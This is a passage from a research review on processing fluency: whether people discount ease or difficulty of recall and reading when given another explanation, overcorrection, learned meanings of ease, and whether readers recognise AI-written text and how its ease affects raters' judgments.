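Another weakness of the design is that the description of the music may have changed self-ratings by itself. In every row of the table, students rated themselves as more assertive if they had heard that the music brings back insecure memories. The attribution account predicts this difference in all four rows, but the description alone could also produce it. For example, students who expected the music to stir up assertive memories may have felt less assertive than they thought they should. The main statistical test cannot separate these explanations, because the interaction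 it measures is arithmetically the same as the average difference between the two columns. Groups who heard the descriptions but recalled nothing could have shown how much the descriptions alone changed self-ratings.

The columns differ by 1.7 and 2.0 points for students who recalled six acts, but by only 0.3 and 0.4 for those who recalled twelve. A uniform effect of the description would not produce this pattern, which suggests that the music explained away ease better than difficulty. But each group had only 9 or 10 students, and a rough calculation from the published statistics shows that the discrepancy is only about twice its standard error. The easy task also may not have felt very easy. On a scale from 1 (easy) to 9 (difficult), students rated recalling six acts at 5.9 and twelve at 6.7, a difference that was not reliable.

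### How firm the ease-of-recall effect is

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples before making a judgment. A positive correlation means that people judged by ease, and a negative one means that they judged by the number of examples. In conditions designed to produce the basic effect, the correlation averaged 0.25 when the judgment concerned the thing people had been thinking about.

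The meta-analysis includes 22 such results from people who had another explanation for their feeling, such as music or an oddly shaped room. These averaged −0.25, against 0.14 for all the others, which include other attempts to weaken the effect. So the supplied explanations reversed the average effect rather than just eliminating it. This is not necessarily overcorrection, because people who disregard the difficulty of finding twelve examples still have twelve examples, which support a stronger conclusion than six.

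Weingarten and Hutchinson also estimated how much of the effect is explained by people's reports of ease. In the basic conditions, reported ease accounted for a correlation of about 0.11, and something unidentified accounted for about another 0.11. Possible explanations for the second part include conflicting examples that come to mind unprompted and greater confidence in examples that were easy to find.

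If an explanation removed only the influence of felt ease, the correlation should therefore fall to about 0.1. It fell to −0.25, so people must have started relying on something else, probably the number of examples. Schwarz's theory allows for this switch, but it also predicts that people stop using the feeling, and the evidence for that is thin. Only seven of the results with a supplied explanation can be used to calculate the path through felt ease. In these, the path was 0.07, compared with 0.10 in the other studies, and the remaining influence was −0.36, compared with 0.03. People therefore seem to have kept using ease while giving more weight to something else. But with so few results, the margin of error is about 0.12, so the influence of felt ease could have vanished.

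Yahalom and Schul (2016) likewise report changes in the ease-of-recall effect that they think neither distraction nor misattribution can explain. They emphasize how people perceive the background to the situation in which they judge.

A bigger problem is that the basic effect may be much weaker than the published studies suggest. Weingarten and Hutchinson estimated that publication bias, the tendency to publish successful results, had inflated it by up to 50 percent. The effect averaged 0.14 in unpublished studies and 0.28 in published ones. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzed the data with more weight on large samples and put the corrected average at almost zero. It also examined 128 published tests, of which 83 percent were significant. Based on how many of these only just reached significance, it estimated that about 8 percent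 would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, but large replications support the same conclusion. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the original assertiveness experiment with 661 people and found no effect on self-ratings. Their three studies of eyewitnesses' confidence, each with more than 300 people, also found no effect. In three of the four studies, people found the longer task harder, so they evidently noticed the difficulty without basing their judgments on it. An earlier replication by David Yeager and colleagues, with 1,323 people, also failed to reproduce the original result.

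These failures also weaken the evidence for misattribution, because an explanation cannot remove an effect that doesn't exist. If researchers mostly published experiments in which the effect appeared in one condition and vanished in another, chance could have produced many of the published cases of successful discounting. The 1991 music experiment is vulnerable to this problem because its groups were small. Weingarten and Hutchinson calculate that an experiment would need about 58 people per group to have a good chance of detecting even the average effect they found.

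### Telling people that others found it hard

Ease of recall may still matter for some judgments. Replication Index suggests that a short exercise is unlikely to change how assertive people think they are, because those views are stable. It points to stronger results when people judged store prices or the quality of their own memory.

An experiment on memory also tested an explanation for difficulty. Researchers at the University of Michigan asked 142 students whether there were large parts of their childhood after age five that they could not remember. Some answered before trying to recall anything, and others answered after recalling 4 or 12 childhood events. Among those who recalled 12, one group had heard that most people find this difficult, and another had heard that most people find it easy.

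| Before answering, students had | Said they could not remember large parts |
|---|---|
| Recalled nothing | 37% |
| Recalled 4 events | 19% |
| Recalled 12 events | 46% |
| Recalled 12, having heard that most people find it difficult | 27% |
| Recalled 12, having heard that most people find it easy | 44% |

Students who could blame the task were less likely to conclude that their memory was poor. The drop from 46 to 27 percent was not statistically reliable, but it became reliable when the analysis left out students who answered "unsure". Students who struggled after hearing that others found the task easy showed no sign of augmentation. Most people probably expect to remember a dozen events from childhood, so these students may have already assumed that the task was easy for others.

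One group answered before recalling anything, so the experiment also separates the effects of ease and difficulty. Compared with that group, recalling 4 events lowered the share reporting a poor memory by 18 percentage points, and recalling 12 raised it by 9. Students therefore used ease as well as difficulty to judge their memory. But the researchers supplied an explanation only for the difficulty, so the experiment does not show whether students would have discounted the ease.

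Schwarz and colleagues had tried much the same thing in their second assertiveness experiment, where they told students that earlier participants had found the task easy or difficult. Ease seemed to matter only when a student's own experience contradicted this information, but the difference between these conditions was far from significant. The researchers suggested that the information was irrelevant, because a person who easily remembers behaving unassertively may be bothered by it whether or not other people can do the same. But other people's difficulty is relevant to a judgment about memory, because it suggests that one's own memory is normal.

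### Hard print and untidy handwriting

People also mistake the difficulty of reading about options for the difficulty of choosing between them. Novemsky, Dhar and colleagues (2007), in *Preference Fluency in Choice*, tested this in four studies. In the first, people read about two cordless telephones and could put off choosing. Seventeen percent put it off when the print was easy to read, and 41 percent when it was hard. Telling people that the font was hard to read removed its influence.

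In the other three studies, people thought of either a few or many reasons for their choice. Difficulty in doing so again made them more likely to put off choosing or pick a compromise option, unless the researchers led them to attribute the difficulty to something unrelated. The products stayed the same, so a harder decision could not have caused the difference.

The font experiment is a clear case of explained difficulty, because readers could see the cause and it had nothing to do with the telephones. The experiment does not show that people would become less ready to choose if told that the print was unusually clear.

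Grading is closer to what raters do. In three experiments published in 2010, Rainer Greifeneder and colleagues found that people judged essays more favorably when the handwriting was legible. They also found that evaluators could control this bias. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a general caution that music might influence judgments had no effect. Handwriting may be easier to correct for because graders can see it and know how it affects reading, whereas people have little idea how music might affect their opinion of an advertisement.

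Comparing only tidy and untidy essays cannot show whether graders discounted ease or difficulty. Suppose they give a tidy essay 7, an ordinary one 6 and an untidy one 5. The gap between tidy and untidy shrinks from 2 points to 1 whether graders make allowances for the untidy essay, raising its mark to 6, or stop rewarding the tidy one, lowering its mark to 6. Without the ordinary essay as a baseline, we cannot tell which mark was biased to begin with. The same applies to experiments in which raters compare a smooth answer with an awkward one.

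### A preview of the word

In 1989 Larry Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse published an experiment that is often cited as evidence that people discount ease when they attribute it to its true cause. People studied a list of words and then took a recognition test. Just before each test word, they saw either the same word or a different one. When this preview was too brief to notice, a matching preview made people more likely to mistake a new word for one they had studied. When they could read the preview, a matching one made them less likely to make that mistake.

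The attribution account explains both results. A matching preview makes the test word easier to read, and people who have not noticed the preview attribute that ease to the study list. People who have noticed the preview attribute the ease to it, and may even attribute too much. Steve Joordens and Philip Merikle replicated both results in 1992.

But the previews that people noticed had also stayed on the screen longer, so something other than awareness could have caused the reversal. Higham and Vokey (2000), in *Judgment heuristics and recognition memory*, compared brief previews that people identified correctly with ones they misidentified. On the attribution account, people who identified the preview should have been less likely to call the test word old, because they knew what had made it easy to read. The results went against this prediction.

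David Huber and colleagues, including Winkielman, proposed a perceptual explanation in 2008. After a brief preview, the mind has already started processing the word, so it is easier to process when it appears again. After a longer preview, the response to the word has begun to weaken, much as the eye adapts to a bright light, so the word is harder to process and seems less familiar. When people in their experiments chose between two words in the memory test, they favored the previewed word after short previews and avoided it after long ones. They favored it even after short previews that they could accurately identify, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness of the preview causes the reversal.

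On this account, people who avoid the previewed word no longer experience any ease that they could discount. Similar adaptation could briefly make a much-repeated phrase harder to process, but it would not explain changes in judgment over hours or days. The earlier finding was that people stop mistaking a word's clarity for memory once they know that its clarity varies. That is better evidence for discounting, because knowing this does not make the words any less clear.

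### Warnings about repetition and truth

In experiments published in 2017, Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg told people that repetition makes claims seem truer and asked them to avoid this bias. The warning correctly explained why repeated claims felt easy to process. It made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

Bernstein, writing about recognition and truth judgments, describes an account that could explain this partial success. Repetition automatically makes a statement feel familiar, but remembering where one encountered it takes deliberate effort. A warning can prompt that effort, but it doesn't stop the statement from feeling familiar. It also gives people a possible explanation for every claim that feels familiar, without identifying the claims they have actually seen. Someone who cannot remember whether a claim appeared earlier has to guess whether to discount it.

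Other warnings work differently. Madeline Jalbert, Eryn Newman and Schwarz found in 2020 that repetition had less influence if people knew, before first reading a set of claims, that half were false. Knowing this probably makes people question the claims as they read, so that they have doubts to remember later. It does not explain to them why a claim later feels easy. In the same year, Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that having people judge the accuracy of claims on first reading protected them from the effect of repetition, but only when they already knew the relevant facts.

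Raters of AI answers might benefit from this second kind of help even if they never identify what makes an answer easy to read. A rater who checks a claim when it first appears and finds it false has a reason to reject it when it is repeated in smoother words. When judging style, a rater may have no fact to check and would then have to rely on discounting.

### Judgments that resist explanation

Some biases persist even when people know about them. For example, background noise seems quieter when it accompanies a sentence people have heard before. In a 1988 study, Larry Jacoby and colleagues told listeners about this bias and asked them to correct for it, but the bias remained.

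Ease has a true explanation here, which misattribution theorists should find awkward. Perhaps the listeners had no separate feeling of ease to set aside, because the noise actually sounded quieter to them. To correct their judgments, they would have needed to know how loud the noise would have sounded with an unfamiliar sentence. Graders, by contrast, can at least try to imagine an essay in tidier handwriting.

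Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz found similar resistance in a 1997 study of emotion. They flashed smiling or scowling faces, too briefly for people to notice, before showing unfamiliar Chinese characters. People preferred the characters that followed smiling faces, even when the researchers had given them another explanation for any feelings they might have. Schwarz's own theory predicts that such an explanation would weaken this preference.

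The faces may have changed people's preferences without producing a feeling they could notice. If so, they had no feeling to explain away. This is plausible, but it limits the theory to feelings that people consciously experience. The study also tested emotional faces rather than ease, so it applies to fluency only if ease influences judgment through equally faint pleasure. The experiments that offered music as an explanation for such effects suggest that people can discount at least some of that pleasure.

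In a related account, Menon and Raghubir (2003) suggest that ease of recall may enter judgments automatically because it is available, even when it is not a good guide. People would then have to remove its influence afterward instead of deciding beforehand whether to use it.

### Whether explained difficulty is a guide to explained ease

The experiments differ in which feeling they gave participants an explanation for and in whether that explanation was true. The table includes Fang and colleagues' experiment with advertisements for comparison.

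| Judgment | Feeling explained | Explanation offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own assertiveness, 6 acts | Ease, though the task felt only slightly easier | Music (false) | Reversed |
| Own assertiveness, 12 acts | Difficulty | Music (false) | Little change |
| Childhood memory | Difficulty | Most people find the task difficult (plausible) | Weaker, but only partly reliable |
| Putting off a choice | Difficulty | Hard-to-read font (true) | Disappeared |
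| Having seen a word before | Ease | Visible preview (true) | Reversed, perhaps for perceptual reasons |
| Truth of a repeated claim | Ease | Repetition (true) | Weaker |
| Loudness of noise | Ease | Earlier hearing (true) | Persisted |
| Liking an advertisement | Ease | Music (false) | Disappeared |

People can discount ease as well as difficulty, and the music experiments give no reason to think that ease is always harder to discount. But the results for difficulty come from too few judgments to be a reliable guide to ease. A researcher also supplied the explanation in those experiments, so they do not show whether people look for a cause more readily when something feels difficult.

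The kind of feeling seems to matter less than whether people can connect it with the explanation as they judge. The readers of the telephone descriptions could see the awkward font, and the students who rated the advertisement could hear the music. The explanation also has to be relevant to the question, as other people's difficulty was to childhood memory but apparently not to assertiveness. Paying attention to the feeling does not seem to be enough to make people discount it. In Weingarten and Hutchinson's meta-analysis, the ease-of-recall effect was about as large in studies where people rated the task's ease just before the main judgment as in the other studies.

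A house style is like a font in that its wording and structure are on the page, where a rater can recognize them while scoring. It is also like a repeated claim, because part of its ease comes from answers the rater read earlier, and the rater can't tell from the page how much. Pointing out the style might therefore work less well than pointing out an awkward font. It might work more like a warning about repetition, which weakens the influence of ease without removing it.

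## Discounting without being told, overcorrection and reversal

In most of the experiments so far, researchers drew people's attention to another cause for the ease or difficulty, such as music or an awkward font. A rater who recognizes a house style has to connect it to the ease of reading without being told. Experiments with surnames and badly printed essays suggest that people sometimes make such connections themselves, but that they can also overcorrect and favor whatever was harder to process.

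### Names that are familiar for an obvious reason

People tend to think a surname is common if it comes to mind easily. In *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks*, Oppenheimer (2004) tested whether this holds when the ease has another obvious cause, such as fame. As Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe the first experiment, participants judged famous surnames such as Nixon, Bush and Lennon to be less common than nonfamous ones, although the famous names came to mind more easily.

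In the second experiment, people also discounted the ease of their own surname and underestimated how common it was. The third used people's initials in a task about how often letters occur. Another explanation for the ease only had to come to mind for participants to discount the ease, even though nobody stated that explanation.

A wish to be different could also explain why people underestimate how common their own surnames are. Jarrett (2012), in *You think your first name is rarer than other people do*, describes a study in which John Kulig asked 247 students to rate how common their first names were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and another 247 students rated the same names. People thought their own names were rarer than the others did, and people whose names were actually rare tended to like them more. Kulig concluded that people want to be different, but that wish cannot explain the result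 for Nixon and Lennon.

Famous names may instead seem rare because a name like "Lennon" brings one man to mind so strongly that people don't think of anyone else with the name. Unkelbach and Greifeneder suggest that participants took the ease as a sign of fame instead of frequency. That would explain why ease stopped making the names seem common, but not why it made them seem rarer than other names.

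### An essay in faint print

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, moved from names to passages of prose, which are closer to what raters judge. He took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programs in English literature and replaced either about a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence. On a scale from −7 to 7 that combined decision and confidence, the original excerpts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17, and the fully altered ones −2.1.

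A thesaurus can also make writing worse, so in another experiment Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. This raised readers' ratings of the author's intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 on a seven-point scale. He also compared two translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Readers who knew that Descartes had written it rated the author as much more intelligent, but the simpler translation still scored higher, by 0.9 points with the name and 0.7 without it. Information about an author can evidently change ratings a lot without making readers discount how easy the text is to read.

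Oppenheimer's last two experiments changed only how the text was printed. In one, 51 students read an essay in either a normal typeface or an awkward italic one. In the other, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or with low toner, which left the text pale and streaked.

| Cause of difficulty and judgment | Normal print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward typeface: author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.04 |
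| Low toner: author's intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Low toner: admission (−7 to 7) | −1.8 | 2.0 |

The awkward typeface lowered the author's rating, but the low toner raised it. Oppenheimer concluded that readers had blamed the toner for their difficulty and then overcorrected. He pointed out that irritation with the page cannot explain the higher ratings, since it should have lowered them.

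It is less clear why the typeface did not have the same effect. Oppenheimer had printed the instructions in it too, so that readers would attribute it to the experimenter rather than the author, and the five readers he interviewed had done so. He suggests that a cause has to be obvious before people discount without a prompt, and that it has to be more obvious when they are short of time than when they are motivated to think carefully. Most people know that faint, streaky print is a fault, but they may not notice that an unusual typeface is slowing them down. However, unless researchers measure separately how obvious a cause is, they can use this explanation for any result.

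The toner experiment was also very small. Based on the published statistics, the real difference in intelligence ratings could be from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. The typeface result barely passed a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. The contrast between the two experiments is harder to attribute to chance, but they also used different essays. Oppenheimer used the best of the six for the typeface experiment and one chosen at random for the toner experiment.

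### Why discounting should stop at the neutral point

The neutral point is the judgment a person would reach without using ease or difficulty as information. As in the worked example about good writing, another cause can make a feeling worthless as evidence, but it can't make the feeling evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a reader would rate an author's intelligence at 4.5 from an essay's content alone, and difficulty lowers the rating to 4. Once the reader blames the toner for the difficulty, the rating should return to 4.5. If it rises to 5, the reader has overcorrected and is rating the author higher because of a printing problem.

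Augmentation does not seem to offer a way around this once we average over readers. Someone who reads a faint essay easily has more reason than usual to think it well written, but other readers will struggle with the same essay. Using the earlier numbers for noise, a careful reader's probability that a text is good averages 0.69 without the noise if the text is good and 0.31 if it is bad. With the noise, the averages are 0.61 and 0.39. Both move toward the starting value of 0.5, because noise makes the experience of reading less informative, but neither crosses it.

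This matters for the toner experiment because readers of the normal print gave the essay a poor admission score of −1.8. If they did so partly because the writing was hard to follow, readers of the faint copy may have blamed the toner for difficulty that the writing caused. Their scores would then rise even if they did not overcorrect. If readers began undecided, at 0, discounting could explain a rise from −1.8 to 0, but not the further rise to 2.0. Oppenheimer did not measure readers' starting opinions, so the amount of overcorrection is uncertain.

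### What accurate correction requires

In a 1994 review, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for unwanted influences on judgment. In their account, people can correct for such an influence only if they notice it, want to remove it, know which way and how far it has pushed their judgment, and have enough control over the judgment to change it. Someone who meets all these conditions except knowing the size of the influence may correct too little or too much.

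Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed a related account, the flexible correction model, in the 1990s. They propose that people correct their judgments according to their own theories of how something has influenced them. If people believe an influence has raised their judgment, they lower it by about as much as they think it rose. A mistaken theory can lead them to correct for a bias they never had, or to make a real one worse.

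In simple arithmetic, the final judgment is the neutral one plus the actual influence minus the influence the person suspects. If faint print lowered the author's rating by about half a point, as the awkward typeface did, readers would have had to add about a point and a half to end up a full point above the neutral rating, overestimating the effect of the print threefold. This is quite possible, because readers can see that print is faint and guess that it counts against the author, but they can't see how much it has lowered their rating.

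People judging a surname have the same problem, since they cannot tell how much of the ease of "Nixon" comes from the president. Schwarz thought people subtract the influence of a feeling when they have little other information. That fits the surname experiment well, because few people know how many Lennons there are, but it fits the toner experiment less well, because those readers had a whole passage to judge.

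People may also be unable to leave ease out of a judgment. In four studies by Menon and Raghubir, the ease of recall still affected people's judgments after they had reason to distrust it. People who can't leave ease out have to estimate its effect and subtract it, which makes overcorrection more likely.

*About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* (Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl, 2013) discusses how attributing ease and interpreting it each affect the validity of a judgment. Overcorrection shows that a correct attribution does not guarantee a valid judgment. The readers of the faint essay were right that the toner made it hard to read, but on Oppenheimer's account they overcorrected for it, which biased their ratings.

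### When ease comes to mean something else

People can also reverse how they use ease without correcting for anything. In *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, Unkelbach (2006) trained some people to treat ease as a sign that a name was new. Participants first saw a list of names. In the training phase, they judged whether names were old or new and learned after each answer whether they were right. For some participants, the old names appeared in colors that contrasted strongly with the background and the new ones in colors that were hard to read. For the others, the new names were easy to read and the old ones were hard to read.

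In the final test, contrast was no longer related to whether a name was old. Participants who had learned that old names were easy to read still tended to call the easy names old, whereas those who had learned the opposite tended to call them new. A second experiment varied ease by having people mentally rotate material instead of by changing the colors.

Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, applied the same method to the tendency to believe repeated statements. People who had learned from feedback that high-contrast statements were usually false later judged such statements false. Because they might have learned a rule about colors without using ease, Unkelbach ran a further experiment that trained people with colors but tested them with black statements on a white background, half of which they had seen before. After the reversed training, people were more likely to call the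 new statements true. Unkelbach and Greifeneder report that Olds and Westerman replicated this in 2012.

These participants had no reason to correct for ease, because in training it had predicted that a statement was false. They used ease as evidence, as people normally do, but took it as a sign of falsehood rather than truth. In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl used a statistical model to estimate separately how remembering a statement and finding it easy to process contribute to belief. They concluded that repetition automatically makes statements easier to process, but that people do not interpret and use this ease automatically.

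Researchers can also tell people what a feeling means, as in the childhood experiment mentioned earlier. In *How Pleasant Was Your Childhood?*, Winkielman and Schwarz (2001) had 395 students recall either 4 or 12 childhood events. They then told some students that pleasant periods fade from memory because people have little reason to dwell on them, and others that unpleasant periods fade because people avoid thinking about them. Finally, the students answered five questions about their childhood, which gave a happiness score from −11 to 19.

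| What students recalled | Told that pleasant periods fade | Told that unpleasant periods fade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 events (hard) | 11.96 | 10.20 |
| 4 events (easy) | 9.82 | 10.58 |

The overall pattern was reliable, and so was the difference between the two groups who recalled 12 events, but the difference between the two groups who recalled 4 was not. Winkielman and Schwarz suggest that difficulty had more influence because students expected recall to be easy and looked for an explanation when it wasn't. They also acknowledge that both statements were about why memories are hard to recall, not why they are easy to recall.

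The harder task also had a clear effect in only one of the two groups, so the ratings did not quite flip. Among students told that pleasant periods fade from memory, those with the harder task rated their childhood 2.1 points happier. Among students told that unpleasant periods fade, the harder task lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The first statement may have been more convincing. At the end, 66 percent of the students who had read it agreed that a pleasant childhood is hard to remember, compared with 51 percent in an earlier test of students who had read neither statement. Among those who had read the second statement, 56 percent agreed that an unpleasant childhood is hard to remember, compared with 49 percent in the earlier test.

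Winkielman and Schwarz were concerned about therapy clients who struggle to recall their childhood and conclude that it must have been unhappy. They recommended that therapists tell clients that most people find this hard, which gives them another explanation for the difficulty. They also suggested asking clients what they believe about memory, because those beliefs affect how they interpret the difficulty.

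Oppenheimer expected that beliefs could reverse his results in the same way. If people came to think that hard texts had more intelligent authors, he reasoned, they should rate those authors more highly. Many students apparently already write as though this were true. In his survey of 110 undergraduates, 86.4 percent admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

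Sometimes asking a different question is enough to change how people interpret ease. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repeated information seems truer than new information, but also more fake. This supports the view that people interpret ease in whichever way their experience suggests for the question at hand, because if repetition only made things more pleasant, it should not make them seem more fake.

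### Telling overcorrection from a new meaning

Overcorrecting for ease and treating it as a bad sign can both make people rate easy items below hard ones, but the two may produce different rankings among the easy items. Suppose two texts each deserve a 5, and ease would normally raise one to 5.2 and the other to 5.8. A reader who suspects the ease and takes a full point off both ends up with 4.2 and 4.8, so the easier text still gets the higher rating. A reader who regards ease as a bad sign might lower the first text by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, which gives 4.8 and 4.2. Rankings can separate the two explanations only if people correct every text by about the same amount. If they subtract more when they feel more ease, both explanations can predict the same order.

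Time pressure could provide another test. Correction usually takes effort, so hurried people should overcorrect less. A meaning learned through feedback should survive time pressure better if, as Unkelbach and Greifeneder think, such learning changes what the feeling of ease immediately suggests. Time pressure should have an intermediate effect when people are told what ease means, as Winkielman and Schwarz did, since they have to remember the statement and apply it.

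### How far a learned meaning carries

Unkelbach's experiment with colors and repetition suggested that a meaning learned from one kind of ease carries over to another, but Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found limits to this. In their first experiment, people found it harder to learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color contrast. In the second, people learned to do this with color contrast but did not carry it over to repeated statements.

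The difference may lie in the final test. Unkelbach's statements were all in black and white, so only repetition made some easier than others. Silva and colleagues varied color and repetition independently, which gave people a chance to tell the two kinds of ease apart and apply what they had learned only to color. This would fit Vogel and colleagues' view that people can separate two kinds of ease when both are present. It also makes the original transfer less convincing as evidence that all ease feels the same.

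The meanings people already attach to easy reading can also be hard to change. *Fluent processing leads to positive stimulus evaluations* reports that people judged easy items favorably even when the base rates (how common good and bad items were) suggested a negative judgment. A rater might likewise learn that most of a model's answers are poor and still prefer the smoother ones. Raters might learn more from feedback showing that the *smooth* answers in particular are poor, but the work by Silva and colleagues suggests that they might not apply that lesson to a different kind of smoothness.

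People may also learn from experience that ease means little. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022), in *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, had people press keys in a repeating 12-step sequence without telling them about it. The signals came at a steady pace in half of the training blocks, which made responding easier, and at irregular intervals in the other half. Later, participants judged whether short sequences were old or new. When the pace was steady, they were no more inclined to answer "old", but they told old sequences from new ones more accurately.

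Participants seem to have stopped treating the steady pace itself as a sign of familiarity and used the easier conditions to judge better, which differs from both correction and reversal. But all 26 participants in the analysis had trained with both paces. Without a comparison group trained with only one, the experiment does not show that the varied training prevented the usual bias.

### Preventing the ease

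In all these explanations, people still process some items more easily than others. In *False fame prevented* (2010), Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack tried to prevent that difference. They suspected that people silently pronounce the words they read, and that words seem easier the second time partly because the mouth has already rehearsed them. If so, stopping the rehearsal should keep the extra ease from arising. In three studies, they reported that blocking rehearsal prevented the effects of ease without people having to correct their judgments.

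The explanation is disputed. In *On the (Elusive) Role of Oral Motor-Movements in Fluency-Based Memory Illusions*, Westerman, Klin and Lanska (2015) examined the proposal that the speech muscles are responsible and, as the title indicates, found their role hard to establish. But the logic of Topolinski and Strack's studies holds whatever part the mouth plays. If an instruction or a second task makes an effect of ease disappear, people may have discounted the ease or may never have felt it.

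A researcher can check whether people are discounting ease by measuring it separately from their judgments, for example by timing how long they take to read each text. If they still read one text faster but no longer rate it higher, they have probably stopped using ease to judge it. If the difference in reading speed has disappeared too, there may be no difference in ease left to discount. Asking people how easy a text felt is less reliable, because explaining the ease can also change their answers, as it did in Fang and colleagues' experiment with advertisements.

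## Do readers recognize AI text, and do they then rate it lower?

Raters can discount the reading ease that a model's house style creates only if they notice the style and connect it with that ease. Most research on AI text addresses the simpler question of whether readers can tell that an AI wrote it. A few readers almost always can, but most do little better than guessing. Readers also tend to like a text less when told that an AI wrote it, but this is weak evidence of discounting.

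### Telling AI text from human text

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people of news texts written by humans or by one of six language models. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart, even when the model was small. People who reported more expertise in the subject did better. But participants judged only about two texts each on average, so they had little chance to get used to any model's style, unlike a rater who scores AI answers all day.

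Experience with using language models for writing seems to help readers recognize AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to read English nonfiction articles, half by humans and half by AI. In the first batch of 60 articles, the four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also 52 percent of the human ones. They were practically guessing, yet their self-rated confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5. The other five readers, who often used language models for writing or editing, flagged 93 percent of the AI articles and only about 4 percent of the human ones.

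These five then read another 240 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300, although nobody told them which of their answers were right.

The researchers did not choose the five at random from frequent users. One of the first readers they hired did extremely well, so they looked for four more with a similar background, who also did well. This suggests that the background matters, but five people are too few to show how common the skill is. One of the five also did poorly on o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, flagging only 17 percent of its articles and none of those it wrote with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

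In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had 19 specialists in language technology try to tell AI text from human text in almost 9,000 examples in nine languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6 percent and ranged from about 50 percent for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100 percent for some news. Most of the time they saw a human text beside an AI text, which is easier than judging one text alone. Raters often see two answers side by side as well, but an AI usually wrote both.

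All these readers knew they were looking for AI. In ordinary reading, people may not think of it. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan found that people thought less of the sender of an everyday message when they learned that AI had written it. But when nobody mentioned AI, people rarely suspected it and judged the sender about as favorably as if they knew a person had written the message. Participants in the fame experiments may likewise not have thought of the list they had read.

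Even a reader who recognizes AI text may not know why it is easy to read. Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain each decision. The five frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53 percent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 percent, including the habit of always listing three things. Stock phrases and predictable sentence patterns could well make an article easier to read, but other clues have nothing to do with ease. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 percent of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70 percent of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Noticing an invented expert called Emily gives a reader good reason to suspect AI, but doesn't explain why the article was easy to read.

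### When readers take ease as a sign of a human author

Many readers have the link between ease of reading and authorship backwards. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-4o continue 672 Czech texts of many kinds, then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words of the real continuation. Each of 254 native speakers saw 17 pairs. For each pair, they said which text was easier to read, then which one a human had written. Some participants were told after every pair whether they were right, and the others only at the end.

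Participants without feedback were right 55.4 percent of the time. They did worst when they felt most certain, and were then wrong more often than right. Participants with feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time and improved as they went along.

In both groups, people found the AI text easier to read in about 70 percent of pairs, yet they tended to think a human had written the easier text. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times as high when a person found the human text easier as when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the odds were 3.4 times as high. These figures suggest, by a rough calculation, that people thought the easier text was the human one in about two-thirds of pairs without feedback and in a little over half with it.

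Feedback made no noticeable difference to how often people found the AI text easier, so it seems to have changed what they took ease to mean, as the learned-meaning account predicts. The study is also a more natural test than Unkelbach's training experiments, because the researchers did not arrange for ease to predict the answer or tell people which signs to look for. However, participants answered the question about ease just before the one about authorship, which may have made them rely on ease more.

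People who used AI more often were no more accurate in this study, which seems to conflict with Russell and colleagues' results. But Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose, whereas Russell and colleagues' best readers used them to write and edit. The Czech excerpts were also much shorter than the English articles, so readers had less text to judge.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found a similar belief about poetry in 2024. They took poems by ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, write poems in the style of each. People correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a poem 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. They generally rated the AI poems higher when they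 weren't told who wrote them. Telling people that a poem was by an AI lowered their ratings, whether or not it was true.

Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they more often said that a poem didn't make sense when a human had written it. They apparently thought a poem was more likely to be by a person if it was easy to understand.

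In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts that the AI poems were more popular because they were easier, but objects to the claim that they are indistinguishable from the human poems. ChatGPT used very few poetic forms, so a simple rule can tell the two apart. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. It is right for about 88 percent of the poems of each kind. Davis devised the rule after looking at these poems, but it is also right for 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology.

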